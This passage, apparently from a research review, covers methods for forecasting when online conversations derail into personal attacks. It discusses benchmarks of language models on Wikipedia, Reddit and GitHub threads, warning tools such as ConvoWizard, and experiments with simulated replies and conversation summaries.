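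CRAFT has no affect scores among its inputs, and nobody knows what the numbers in its context encoder represent. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil say that finding out which features of the comment order matter will require more transparent models. To isolate emotion, researchers could give a model only the affect scores, first in the true order and then shuffled, and compare the results. In *Conversation Derailment Forecasting with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023), Altarawneh, Agrawal and colleagues still listed adding explicit emotion or sentiment values as future work.

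*Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (Litchiowong, 2026) comes closer to studying how emotions develop over a conversation. Its premise is that two people can attach different feelings to the same word, as when one partner says "Fine" to settle a matter and the other hears surrender. For each word that both speakers use, an emotion classifier estimates the mix of emotions in each person's messages containing it. The difference between the two mixes is scored from 0 to 1. If one editor's messages about a "source" are 70% neutral and 30% annoyed, and the other's are 20% neutral and 80% annoyed, the difference is 0.5.

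Litchiowong connects this mismatch to a mathematical model of how people repair misunderstandings. If q is the probability that a speaker tries to repair one, its next value is

q′ = σ(β(αq − κ))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, α is the benefit when both people try, β is how strongly people respond to that benefit, and κ is the cost of trying, which increases with the mismatch. When βα is greater than 4, a slow increase in κ can make repair collapse suddenly. With α = 2 and β = 3, the collapse comes when κ passes 1.138, and repair does not recover until κ falls below 0.862. A system close to such a tipping point takes longer to settle after each disturbance, so the model predicts larger fluctuations before a breakdown.

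In 652 Wikipedia conversations, the mismatch fluctuated more when the conversation was going to derail. The effect size was 0.26 standard deviations. If the values follow bell curves, the mismatch would fluctuate more in a randomly chosen derailing conversation than in a randomly chosen calm one about 57% of the time. The same calculation for differences in vocabulary, without any emotion, gave a larger effect of 0.36, or about 60%. Both effects were stronger than those for toxicity and sentiment. The evidence from 1,169 ChangeMyView conversations was mixed.

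This is some evidence that variability in affect precedes derailment, but the signal is weak. It also can't yet be used for forecasting, because Litchiowong's estimate of what a word means to a speaker uses the whole conversation, including later messages.

### Thirteen models on the same test

By 2025 researchers had proposed several successors to CRAFT but had tested them in different ways. Some assumed that the system knows how long the conversation will last, and some did not mention adjusting the alarm threshold. Tran and colleagues therefore ran 13 models five times each on the 19,578 Reddit conversations, under the same rules. These are the averages for six of the models.

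| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 73.7% | 36.0% | 4.2 |
| Phi4 14B | 70.5% | 78.4% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 |

BERT and DeBERTaV3 are language models that researchers adapt to classify text. The last three models generate text, as chatbots do, and Tran and colleagues fine-tuned them to answer yes or no when asked whether the conversation would derail. Only the text-generating models exceeded 70%. Gemma2 also scored highest on Wikipedia, with 69.2% compared with CRAFT's 64.8%.

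Gemma2's improvement over CRAFT comes entirely from fewer false alarms. It misses more of the derailing conversations than CRAFT, but wrongly flags 34.2% of the calm ones, compared with 55.5% for CRAFT. CRAFT also has the longest horizon, which illustrates the earlier point about systems that raise alarms quickly.

Gemma2 has about 150 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as CRAFT and scored eight points higher. It was still the best model when Kim and colleagues used it in May 2026, with 70.9% accuracy and a false positive rate of 34.3%. But all 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist, so 71% is not necessarily the limit of what language models can do. The labels may also limit accuracy, since no model can predict from the text whether a moderator will happen to overlook a rude comment.

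### Forecasts that recover

One of the Reddit conversations opens with "Your entire premise is a non sequitur." A second person asks what that means, then discusses with a third whether people overvalue memorising facts, and the conversation never turns into personal attacks. A model might reasonably raise an alarm at the opening, but it should lower its estimate of the risk once the replies turn out to be calm. Accuracy doesn't measure whether it does, because under the usual rule a single alarm counts as a prediction of hostility, whatever the model estimates later.

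Tran and colleagues introduced forecast recovery to measure this. A recovery occurs when the model raises an alarm at some point but its last forecast before the outcome is below the threshold again. It is correct if the conversation stays civil and incorrect if it derails. With CR correct recoveries and IR incorrect ones among N test conversations,

Recovery = CR/N − IR/N

Suppose a model withdraws its alarm in three out of ten conversations, of which two stay civil and one ends in an attack. Its recovery is 2/10 − 1/10 = 0.1, or +10 percentage points. In the example of Marta and Joel, with a threshold of 0.55, the estimate rises to 0.60 after the fourth message and drops to 0.50 after the fifth. This does not count as a recovery, because the estimate rises again to 0.70 after the sixth message. It would have counted if Joel had apologised instead and the estimate had ended at 0.30.

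Tran and colleagues show that recovery equals the accuracy a model would have if only its last forecast counted, minus its accuracy under the usual rule. Adding a model's published recovery and accuracy figures therefore gives the accuracy of its last forecast.

| Model | Accuracy if any alarm counts | Recovery | Accuracy of the last forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | +4.9 | 67.7% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | +1.1 | 70.0% |
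| DeBERTaV3-large, latest comment only | 67.9% | −3.5 | 64.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | +2.9 | 73.6% |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | +1.8 | 72.8% |
| Gemma2 9B, latest comment only | 68.7% | −4.7 | 64.0% |

CRAFT has the highest recovery of all 13 models, partly because it has so many false alarms to recover from. Mistral and Gemma2 are almost equal in accuracy, but Mistral has higher recovery, so it might be the better choice for a tool that shows people the current risk during a conversation.

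For the rows marked "latest comment only", Tran and colleagues gave each model one comment at a time, without the rest of the conversation. This test is similar to removing CRAFT's context encoder. Losing the context reduced recovery more than accuracy. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points for Gemma2 and 1.0 for DeBERTaV3, while recovery fell by 6.5 and 4.6 points and became negative, meaning that the models withdrew more correct alarms than false ones.

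The usual rule hides most of the loss from removing context because it still counts an alarm after the model no longer has the insult that triggered it in its input. When only the last forecast counts, Gemma2 without context falls 8.8 points, from 72.8% to 64.0%. The usual rule probably also helped CRAFT without its context encoder, so the published accuracies may understate how much that version lost.

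So the earlier conversation matters a good deal for judging the current state of a discussion. The test doesn't show how the models use it. They may be tracking a trend in tension, or they may use the earlier comments only to identify what the latest one refers to.

### Why the models mostly recognise present tension

Researchers train these models on a slightly different task from the one they use them for. In training, CRAFT always received a conversation up to the last comment before the outcome, so in effect it learned to predict whether the next comment would be an attack. In use, it predicts after every comment whether an attack will come at any later point. Tran and colleagues trained all 13 models this way because earlier research had found it the most effective.

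In training, the sharp opening of the conversation about the non sequitur would appear only together with the calm replies, under the label "civil". The conversations labelled as derailing all stop just before an attack, when people are often already tense. A model can do well on such examples by detecting tension at the end of the text, without learning which tense moments pass. Given the sharp opening alone, it is then likely to overestimate the risk. Kim and colleagues describe this as a bias towards detecting immediate tension at the expense of longer-term dynamics.

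The best thresholds fit the explanation that the models overestimate risk. Tran and colleagues found the threshold that gave the highest accuracy in each of 30 training runs of the six best models. The average was 0.65, and 28 of the 30 were above 0.5, roughly the value one might expect if the estimates were accurate. Without these tuned thresholds, the models lost between 1.3 and 3.6 points of accuracy. The thresholds could also be high because an alarm is final under the usual rule, so waiting for stronger evidence can help even when every estimate is accurate.

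An obvious remedy is to train on earlier points in each conversation as well, as Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard did with BERT in 2021. They made several training examples from each conversation by cutting it off after different comments, gave them all the conversation's final label, and weighted the incomplete ones less. On Wikipedia, the average warning lengthened from 2.60 to 2.85 comments, and the share of successful alarms that came only at the last comment before the attack fell from 17.5% to 7.5%, while F1 fell slightly. On Reddit, F1 dropped from about 68.5 to 61.7. They attribute this drop to unfiltered toxic comments, since each noisy conversation now produced several noisy examples. They also suspect that many derailments have no early signs, so a friendly opening labeled "derails" would teach a model very little.

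In *Conversation Modeling to Predict Derailment*, Yuan and Singh (2023) also trained their model to estimate how many comments remained before the attack. If a conversation derails at the fourth comment, the right answers after the first three are 3, 2 and 1. For calm conversations, they set the answer to the largest distance in the data. They also trained on incomplete conversations, but always kept at least half of the comments. Accuracy on Wikipedia rose from 62.9% to 65.2%. On Reddit it stayed at about 64%, while recall rose from 56.2% to 73.8% and the false positive rate from 27.6% to 45.2%, so the model had mainly become more likely to raise an alarm. On both sites, warnings came slightly closer to the attack on average than before.

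Other designs have not lengthened the warnings by much either. In *Knowledge-Aware Conversation Derailment Forecasting Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2024), the average warning from each of eight model versions came 2.4 to 3.0 comments ahead on Wikipedia and 3.8 to 4.2 comments ahead on Reddit. Kim and colleagues kept the training the same but changed the alarm rule so that the system sometimes waits for another comment.

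Yuan and colleagues published the newest results on the 19,578 conversations in August 2026, and these do not show that the problem has been solved. They tested the forecasts separately at each of the last five comments before the outcome, and every model did better as the outcome came closer. Models would be expected to improve in this way if they recognise present tension, but also if they gradually collect evidence. With the full training data, a standard language model slightly outperformed the team's own system, which learns from speech acts.

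Yuan and colleagues also question the rule that a single alarm decides the result, because one mistaken early forecast can label a conversation hostile even if it stays calm. They instead average the forecasts over all the comments, so a model scores higher if its estimates are high early and stay high. Averaged over training sets of different sizes, their system scored highest on Reddit by this measure, but it did only about as well as the standard model under the usual rule. The average is a fairer test of the forecasts than of the alarms, because its final value is not known until the conversation ends.

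## Deciding when to warn: a writing aid, a human forecasting game and delayed alarms

A forecast of derailment is only useful if it reaches someone who can act on it, such as a moderator or one of the people arguing. In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) built ConvoWizard, a browser extension that shows ChangeMyView users CRAFT's estimate of how tense their discussion is and how their unfinished reply would change it.

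### A warning beside the reply box

ConvoWizard starts when a user clicks "reply". It scores the existing comments and displays a warning on a red background if the estimated tension is above 0.55. While the user types, it rescores the conversation every five seconds with the draft included. A second box turns red if the draft raises the estimate, or green if the draft lowers it in an already tense conversation. Joel might have typed "You always do", seen the box turn red and deleted the sentence.

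The messages mention only tension, because the researchers did not want to blame users or tell them what to post. They also checked each volunteer's posting history, since a troll could use the tool to find the most provocative wording.

For the first 30 days, every volunteer had the full tool. Forty-seven people finished this phase and answered a survey. Fourteen finished a second, 60-day phase, in which the extension randomly showed or hid its feedback for each post and recorded drafts either way. The researchers then made 334 pairs of replies, each with one reply written with the feedback and one without. Both replies in a pair came from the same person, in conversations of similar estimated tension.

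Every respondent said they had some sense of when a discussion might turn uncivil. One watched for "you" and for absolute words such as "always", a rule that would have flagged Joel. Even so, 68.1% had posted an uncivil comment they later regretted.

Of the respondents, 77.1% found the tool at least somewhat useful, and 54.3% said it had stopped them from getting into a fight. But 61.7% named false alarms as a common problem, compared with 34.1% who named missed tension. "It seemed to say everything was in danger of tension," one wrote. Another stopped paying much attention to the score for drafts because the tool's assessment kept changing. The complaints about false alarms are consistent with CRAFT's original test, in which it flagged about half of the calm Reddit conversations. People who volunteer for a study of civility are likely to be more patient with such a tool than the average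 user.

The recorded drafts show small differences in how people wrote.

| | Tense, feedback off | Tense, feedback on | Calm, feedback off | Calm, feedback on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time | 174.2 s | 189.5 s | 124.3 s | 133.4 s |
| Correlation of time with the draft's estimated tension | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Replies classed as formal | 81.8% | 87.1% | 92.8% | 92.1% |
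| Sentences that are questions | 15.3% | 20.4% | 11.6% | 14.3% |

In tense conversations, users with the feedback took 9% longer, wrote more formally and asked more questions. In calm conversations they took 7% longer, an increase that was not statistically significant. Chang and colleagues therefore treat the extra time in tense conversations as a response to the warnings, but the gap between 7% and 9% is too small to show that the warnings caused it.

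In tense conversations, a draft's estimated tension tended to rise slightly as the user worked on it without the feedback, and to fall slightly with the feedback. Both correlations are close to zero, and the users could see the same score that the researchers used to measure success. One participant avoided words that the program seemed to react to, "whether or not I was being confrontational". A lower score could mean a kinder reply or just one with fewer of those words. The researchers did not test whether the other person answered more politely, or whether fewer conversations ended in an attack.

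### A ranked list for Wikipedia's administrators

The same research group also built a prototype tool for moderators. Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators for about an hour each and asked them to try it. The tool used CRAFT's risk estimates to rank live discussions on eight talk pages, including those about Donald Trump and global warming. An arrow beside each discussion showed how much the latest comment had changed the estimate.

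Some of the administrators already tried to prevent quarrels. They joined a discussion to bring it back to its subject, left a neutral comment or reminded people of the rules. They cannot block anyone because of a forecast, since Wikipedia's rules require an actual offence before any sanction. One administrator found even friendly comments ineffective, because editors assume that an uninvolved administrator who joins in is preparing to punish someone.

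Finding the right discussions in time was also difficult. One administrator knew of 60 or more that would always be at risk, far too many to follow, and mostly found trouble by chance or on request. The nine also disagreed about how predictable attacks are. Four were confident that they could predict one anywhere on Wikipedia, while the other five were confident only in particular contexts.

Five of them judged by what people wrote, including their tone. The other four relied only on context, such as the topic, the number of participants and how experienced they were. The Wikipedia collection can't show whether the topic helps predict attacks, because the two conversations in each pair come from the same talk page. Editors' experience did not help predict attacks there.

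Five administrators thought that the scores and arrows would help them find discussions at risk, and the score after each comment mostly matched their own judgement. Some of the exceptions were discussions that they expected to stop. In one, the final comment had a high score, but an administrator predicted that its author would "rage quit" instead of attacking anyone. Losing an editor also harms Wikipedia, but a model trained only on personal attacks would classify the departure as a calm ending.

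The administrators also wanted to know who had started the trouble. Wikipedia editors use the term "civil POV pushing" for staying polite while pressing a point of view until someone else loses patience. A forecast for the whole discussion cannot identify the person provoking the others. Schluger and colleagues caution against using current models to assign blame. One administrator would trust software to flag a heated discussion but was less inclined to trust it to recommend a block.

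### Do early warnings prevent attacks?

At least one company has put this kind of forecast into a product. In May 2022, Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, announced a "Constructive Conversations Reminder" (Nextdoor, 2022). It uses a model to predict from the whole comment thread whether the conversation is likely to become heated. If so, it shows a pop-up with advice before the user starts writing.

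Nextdoor's *Transparency Report 2022* (2023) gives results for two other reminders, which respond to what a user has already drafted. People edited or withheld their post 36% of the time after a warning about offensive language, and nearly 30% of the time after one about election posts. The report has no such figure for the thread warning. In a press release about the report, Nextdoor said that its AI features had contributed to a 35% fall in reports of harmful content. There was no control group, and Nextdoor's "harmful" category covers problems such as fraud and violence, not insults, which it classes as "hurtful".

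A randomised trial on Twitter offers better evidence about warnings in general. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) studied 219,052 users who had tried to send a reply that a classifier rated as offensive. Half of them saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review the reply before sending it. Over six weeks, this group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the other half, with no significant change in their total number of replies. The prompted tweets also received fewer offensive answers, so a warning to one person can affect how others behave. But users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, and they became more likely to do so as they saw more prompts.

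Advice can also work before anyone has written anything offensive. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with 97,616 people posting on Reddit, which found that guidance during drafting can improve compliance with a community's rules. The guidance came from fixed rules about the post and the account, not from a forecast of the discussion.

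The content of an intervention also matters. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (2026), bots replied to people who had posted insults. Those who received an appreciative reply posted fewer insults in the following week, but apologetic replies had an adverse effect. So a correct forecast could still lead to a harmful intervention. None of these experiments tested a warning based on a forecast of derailment, so it remains unproven that such warnings prevent attacks.

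### People in the model's place

False alarms were the main complaint about ConvoWizard, and Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether people would raise fewer of them. They turned forecasting into a game for nine student volunteers. Players read a ChangeMyView conversation one comment at a time. After each comment, they could either predict an attack, which ended the game, or reveal the next comment. They won by predicting an attack before it appeared, or by reaching the end of a calm conversation without predicting one.

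After a warm-up, each volunteer played two rounds of ten conversations, half of which ended in an attack. The researchers used the same 84 conversations in both rounds but gave them to different players, so nobody saw the same one twice. Players found out after each conversation whether they had been right.

In the first round, the players raised false alarms in 24.4% of the calm conversations and caught 48.9% of the attacks. In the second, they raised false alarms in 15.6% and caught 55.6%, for an accuracy of 70%. Gemma2, the best model in the benchmark by Tran and colleagues, raised false alarms in 36.2% of the same calm conversations, but its accuracy was similar to the players' because it caught more of the attacks.

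The players' 15.6% false-alarm rate comes from seven false alarms in 45 attempts at calm conversations, down from eleven in 45 in the first round. With so few attempts, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%, and the improvement between rounds could be luck.

The players raised alarms at a lower average estimated tension than the model did (0.61 versus 0.72), so Kim and colleagues reject the explanation that the players simply demanded stronger evidence. They propose that people can sense when a tense moment is about to pass. Estimated tension fell immediately after 61% of the model's alarms but after only 24% of the players'.

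That difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tension is the model's own estimate. The model raises an alarm only when its estimate is high, and some estimates are high by chance. After one of these, the next estimate will tend to be lower, even if the mood of the conversation has not changed. The players never saw the estimates, so their alarms would not cluster where the estimate was high by chance.

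A fairer comparison uses only the model's false alarms. Tension fell after 71.6% of them overall, and after 78.6% of those where a player had chosen to wait. This modest difference is consistent with some human foresight. A stronger test would need people's own ratings of the tension after each comment, which do not exist for these data.

### Waiting for one more comment

Kim and colleagues then gave the model a way to hold back. When the estimated tension exceeds the threshold T, it no longer raises an alarm at once. It first considers ten possible next replies, written by a second language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on ChangeMyView conversations. The forecasting model scores the conversation again with each simulated reply added. A reply counts as calm if the new estimate is not above T. With C as the number of calm replies, the rule is:

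raise an alarm after comment k if P(derailment | comments 1 to k) > T and C ≤ 7

If eight or more of the ten replies are calm, the system waits for the next real comment and applies the rule again. Researchers who study crisis counselling use similar simulations to find moments when a conversation could turn out well or badly.

A conversation about Leonardo DiCaprio's relationships with much younger women shows the rule at work.

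| Comment | Estimated tension | Calm replies out of ten | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks whether anyone has really tried to police his dating life | 0.50 | 10 | No alarm |
| 2. Answers that calling something "creepy" means calling it unacceptable | 0.59 | 0 | No alarm |
| 3. Asks whether people should therefore not be allowed to call him creepy | 0.65 | 9 | Wait |
| 4. Says that the questioner is "proving my point" | 0.50 | 7 | No alarm |
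| 5. Explains that the question was fair and in good faith | 0.59 | 9 | No alarm |

The threshold was between 0.59 and 0.65, so only the third comment was tense enough for an alarm. That comment could be a sarcastic attack or a real question. Nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the system waited, and the conversation stayed civil. The usual rule would have raised a false alarm. The second comment had no calm simulated replies, but it did not trigger an alarm because its own estimate was below the threshold and the new rule can only delay alarms, not bring them forward.

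Waiting can also be a mistake. In a discussion about God, one person told another to answer an argument properly instead of dismissing it. Estimated tension was again 0.65, and nine of the ten simulated replies were calm. The real reply was a longer argument that ended with "There, that better?", and the estimate fell to 0.47. It rose only to 0.53 after the next comment, and then someone posted a comment that a moderator removed for hostility. The simulation correctly predicted that the estimate would fall in the next turn, but it covered only that turn. None of the simulated replies contained the sarcasm of the real reply, and the forecasting model may have underestimated that sarcasm.

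On the full Reddit test set, the new rule reduced false alarms without changing overall accuracy.

| Alarm rule | Accuracy | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold | 70.9% | 34.3% | 76.1% |
| Wait if more than seven replies are calm | 70.9% | 26.7% | 68.4% |
| Wait at random | 69.4% | 30.2% | 69.0% |
| Higher threshold, no simulation | 70.0% | 26.7% | 66.8% |

Among 1,000 conversations, half of which end in an attack, the new rule would raise about 38 fewer false alarms and miss about 38 more attacks. The tradeoff is better when attacks are rare. On a forum where 10 in every 1,000 conversations end in an attack, false alarms would fall from about 340 to 264, and the rule would miss less than one additional attack. But precision would rise only from 2.2% to 2.5%, so nearly all the alarms would still be false.

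Most of this improvement doesn't require simulation. A higher threshold produced the same false positive rate, with recall only 1.6 points lower than under the new rule. The researchers picked that threshold using the test data, which slightly favours it, so the simulations may add a little more than 1.6 points. On Wikipedia, the new rule reduced false alarms by less and slightly lowered accuracy, and a well-chosen threshold could have done better. The civility filter probably explains the weaker result, since it leaves few heated moments from which a conversation could recover.

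The real replies give some idea of what the system was detecting. When it kept its alarm, the next comment more often contained phrases such as "people like you" and "you sound like". When it waited, phrases such as "would argue that" and "use the word" were more common, as people softened their claims or discussed what a term meant. As with the earlier pragmatic features, the difference is largely whether people address the argument or each other.

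### Writing out the rest of the conversation

In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) started from the observation that detecting an attack is much easier than predicting one. BART, a fairly small language model, identified which Wikipedia conversations derailed with 95.5% accuracy when it could read the final comment, but only 65.4% when it could not. To forecast derailment, they therefore had another model write the missing part of the conversation and then looked for an attack in the result.

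They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a larger model, on real disputes, because ordinary chatbots are trained to avoid writing insults. The model wrote five possible continuations of each test conversation. A classifier then classified each continuation together with the real comments before it, and the majority result became the forecast.

On Wikipedia, this raised accuracy from 65.4% to 69.2% with BART as the classifier, and from 64.5% to 71.4% with Mistral. On a separate set of ChangeMyView conversations, Mistral's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.1%. Those conversations are unusually easy to classify. Each has four comments, and the last is either a personal attack or a comment that changed the original poster's mind, so the model never has to distinguish an attack from an ordinary disagreement.

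Zhang, McKeown and Muresan also tested whether labels for each speaker's social stance would improve forecasts. GPT-4o labelled every comment on four scales, which were power (from submissive to assertive), benevolence (from confrontational to supportive), arousal (from calm to energetic) and political leaning. Benevolence and arousal are close to affect, so this partly tests whether explicit emotional information improves a forecast.

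| Forecast from generated continuations | Wikipedia | ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 69.2% | 89.2% |
| BART with stance labels | 69.2% | 91.1% |
| Mistral | 71.4% | 93.1% |
| Mistral with stance labels | 68.6% | 93.8% |

The labels did not help on Wikipedia, where they made Mistral's forecasts less accurate. The gains on ChangeMyView amount to about five conversations for BART and two for Mistral, out of roughly 260 in the test set. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 70% of the time, so more accurate labels might help more. The test also added all four scales at once, so its results don't show what benevolence or arousal contributed.

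In these main tests, the model received every comment except the last, so its input in effect revealed when the conversation would end. The 71.4% figure is therefore not comparable with the benchmark results.

When the model wrote the rest of a Wikipedia conversation from its first four comments, accuracy improved by less than one point with either classifier, BART or Mistral. When it started from the first two comments, accuracy rose 0.8 points with BART and fell 1.5 with Mistral. Kim and colleagues tried a related method in the full forecasting task, averaging the estimated tension over their ten simulated replies. Accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 70.9% for the same model without simulation.

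## Disputes on GitHub: do the warning signs carry over to another community?

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Anyone can open an issue to report a bug or request a feature, or a pull request to offer a change to the code, and each has its own comment thread. Researchers used conversations from Wikipedia and ChangeMyView to develop most of the forecasting methods described above, so GitHub is a good place to test whether the same warning signs work elsewhere.

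### How programmers quarrel

People go to ChangeMyView to argue, but many quarrels on GitHub start when someone can't get software working. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, labelled 124,757 conversations from 340 projects, using a small language model for the first pass and people for the doubtful cases. Only 946 (0.76%) were toxic, meaning they contained rude or hostile language that could make a contributor feel unwelcome. Half of all the conversations had three comments or fewer, so a forecasting system has little text to work from.

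Rahman and colleagues say toxicity on GitHub is often subtle, as in a condescending code review. But in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025) found that profanity was the most common kind in 2,828 projects, followed by trolling and insults. Their counts come from an automatic detector, which probably finds swearing more easily than condescension.

Programmers also get angry at software. In *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025), a study of bug reports, about 14% of the toxic cases targeted a tool. Even detectors made for software projects can misclassify such anger. When Rahman and colleagues tested one called ToxiShield on 5,000 conversations, it often flagged isolated frustration, and its F1 for toxic conversations was only 0.148. Nemotron-3-Super, a large general-purpose model, made the opposite mistake on another collection, missing half of the 202 toxic threads but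 raising no false alarms in the 696 civil ones. Both programs were given the toxic comments, so predicting such comments before they appear should be harder still.

### The comments before the toxic one

Those 898 threads come from *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, March 2025). The researchers started with 404 threads that moderators had locked as "too heated", "spam" or "off-topic". An earlier team had marked the uncivil comments and their tone. GPT-4o picked out the toxic ones, and two of the researchers checked its choices. The researchers dropped threads that opened with a toxic comment, since these had no earlier comments to forecast from. For each toxic thread, they sampled about four neighbouring threads from the same project for comparison.

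The researchers then looked for a warning sign they call a "derailment point", an uncivil comment that comes before the first toxic one, which is the event to forecast. They found one in 127 of the 202 toxic threads, and the other 75 had no such warning. The median distance between the derailment point and the toxic comment was two comments. In 58% of cases the toxic comment followed within eight hours, so a maintainer who was asleep could easily miss the chance to step in.

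Of the derailment points, 45% expressed bitter frustration, 18% impatience and 10% mocking. "Issue not fixed in 30 days? Must be gone!" is an example of impatience. These figures show which kinds of incivility are common, but not which ones predict trouble. Bitter frustration was no more common at derailment points than among all the uncivil but non-toxic comments in the toxic threads, where its share was 47%. The study also has no count of frustrated comments in the civil threads, where users presumably get annoyed about bugs too.

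The wording of the derailment points also differed from that of other comments.

| Comments containing | All comments | Derailment points |
|---|---|---|
| "You", "your" and similar | 40.8% | 66.1% |
| Negations, such as "not" | 39.8% | 62.2% |
| Question words, such as "why" | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| Reasoning words, such as "because" | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Emphasis, such as "actually" | 26.7% | 40.9% |
| Communication verbs, such as "say" | 21.9% | 34.7% |

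The increase in "you" matches the findings from Wikipedia. But all six kinds of word were 1.4 to 1.6 times as common at derailment points, and the comparison does not adjust for comment length, so longer comments could explain all six increases.

The most common cause of toxicity was code or a tool that failed (31%), followed by technical disagreements (25%) and misunderstandings (23%). Outsiders started 76% of the toxic threads, but project contributors wrote 42.5% of the first toxic comments. Rahman and colleagues later looked at the 16 people who had each taken part in at least ten toxic threads. Fifteen were project administrators who had both written toxic comments and tried to moderate. A warning sent to a project's maintainers may therefore reach the person who is about to write a toxic comment.

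### Summarising the conversation first

Hua, Chernogor and colleagues (2024), in *How did we get here?*, proposed forecasting from a summary of conversation dynamics, which describes how people are talking to each other. While an ordinary summary of a debate about capitalism lists the arguments, theirs describes one speaker rudely dismissing another's answer, the other replying sarcastically and then apologising, and the two carrying on calmly.

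They tested the idea on 100 ChangeMyView conversations, leaving out at least the last three comments of each. GPT-3.5 forecast derailment with 67.3% accuracy from such summaries, compared with 60.0% from the transcripts and 58.3% from ordinary summaries. CRAFT reached 56.0%. With so few conversations, the margin of error is about nine points. Students who made the same forecasts were about as accurate with summaries as with transcripts, at around 60%, but took 45 seconds per conversation instead of 132. The students took 31 seconds when a person had written the summary.

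*Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, December 2025) adapted the method to GitHub. Its first prompt takes a language model through a series of steps: identifying the topic, leaving out the technical content, inferring what each person wants, noting their rhetorical strategies, tracking how the tone changes and looking for sources of tension. The model then combines the results into a short summary. A second prompt gives the model only this summary and has it estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the conversation will turn toxic.

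One of these summaries covers a discussion about deprecation warnings, notices that a feature will be withdrawn. The first user suggests a new version number and takes the others' reluctance as a lack of planning. A second user offers a different fix and sarcastically asks for an apology. The first user then threatens to stop contributing and to block people, while the second repeats the offer but stays guarded. The risk is not hard to see because the summary already includes a threat.

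The researchers used two language models to test the method on 159 toxic and 207 civil threads, and then tested it on 308 older GitHub threads that another team had collected. The table shows each method's F1 at the best of four thresholds.

| Method | Their own threads | Outside threads |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 0.580 | not tested |
| Hua and colleagues' summaries, Qwen | 0.747 | 0.754 |
| *Toxicity Ahead*, Qwen | 0.901 | 0.797 |
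| Hua and colleagues' summaries, Llama | 0.850 | 0.734 |
| *Toxicity Ahead*, Llama | 0.852 | 0.776 |

On the researchers' own threads, the new prompt was much better than the older one with Qwen but practically equal to it with Llama. The outside threads are a fairer test, because the researchers had designed the new prompt after studying their own threads. On the outside threads, its advantage was about 0.04 with either model.

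The F1 of 0.901 is far higher than any result on Wikipedia or Reddit, but the task was easier. Imran and colleagues excluded 34 toxic threads that had no warning sign, so every toxic thread in the test contained a comment that two people had already identified as one. The Wikipedia filter did the opposite and removed conversations with early hostility. The number of toxic threads without a warning sign also depends on the definition. The March study found no warning in 75 of 202 toxic threads, most of them the same ones, but the December study also counted strained politeness, such as "I'm terribly sorry, but", as a warning. The researchers cut the toxic threads off just before the first toxic comment but describe no such cut for the civil ones, so the model may have seen those end well. They also acknowledge that the models may have seen some of these public threads in training.

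The F1 score also depends on the share of threads that are toxic. In the March study, an earlier version of the prompt reached an F1 of 0.70, against 0.39 for CRAFT and 0.59 for Hua and colleagues' summaries. But only 15% of the threads in that test were toxic, compared with 43% in December. With 15% toxic threads, the new system would have scored about 0.83 if its recall and false positive rate had stayed the same as in December.

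On the outside threads, the Qwen version caught 55 of 65 toxic threads and wrongly flagged 18 of 243 civil ones, a false positive rate of 7.4%. At the rate Rahman and colleagues found, 76 of 10,000 ordinary GitHub threads would be toxic. If the Qwen version did equally well on those 10,000, it would catch 64 of the toxic threads and raise about 735 false alarms, so 8% of its alarms would be correct. That is poor, but the maintainers of a small project might still prefer reading a dozen summaries to watching every thread.

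### Asking a language model directly

Both summary methods use prompts and require no training. Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett (2025), in *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?*, tested a simpler method on the Wikipedia and Reddit collections. They asked a language model after each comment, starting with the second, whether the conversation would derail. Some prompts included up to 200 worked examples.

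On Wikipedia, GPT-4o reached 68.3% accuracy, slightly more than the 67.4% of the best trained model in their comparison. On Reddit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 64.7%, slightly less than the trained model's 66.6%. The prompted models also gave earlier warnings, which Olpadkar and colleagues count as an advantage. The Reddit results suggest a less flattering explanation. (The false positive rates follow from the published accuracy and recall, since half of the conversations derailed.)

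| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Average horizon | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.7% | 89.3% | 60% | 4.50 | not listed |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 88.7% | 61% | 4.47 | not listed |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.4% | 94.2% | 81% | 5.10 | not listed |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.5% | 96.2% | 81% | 4.91 | $19.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.8% | 89.8% | 66% | 4.55 | $2.58 |
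| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 99.4% | 97% | 5.40 | $0.30 |

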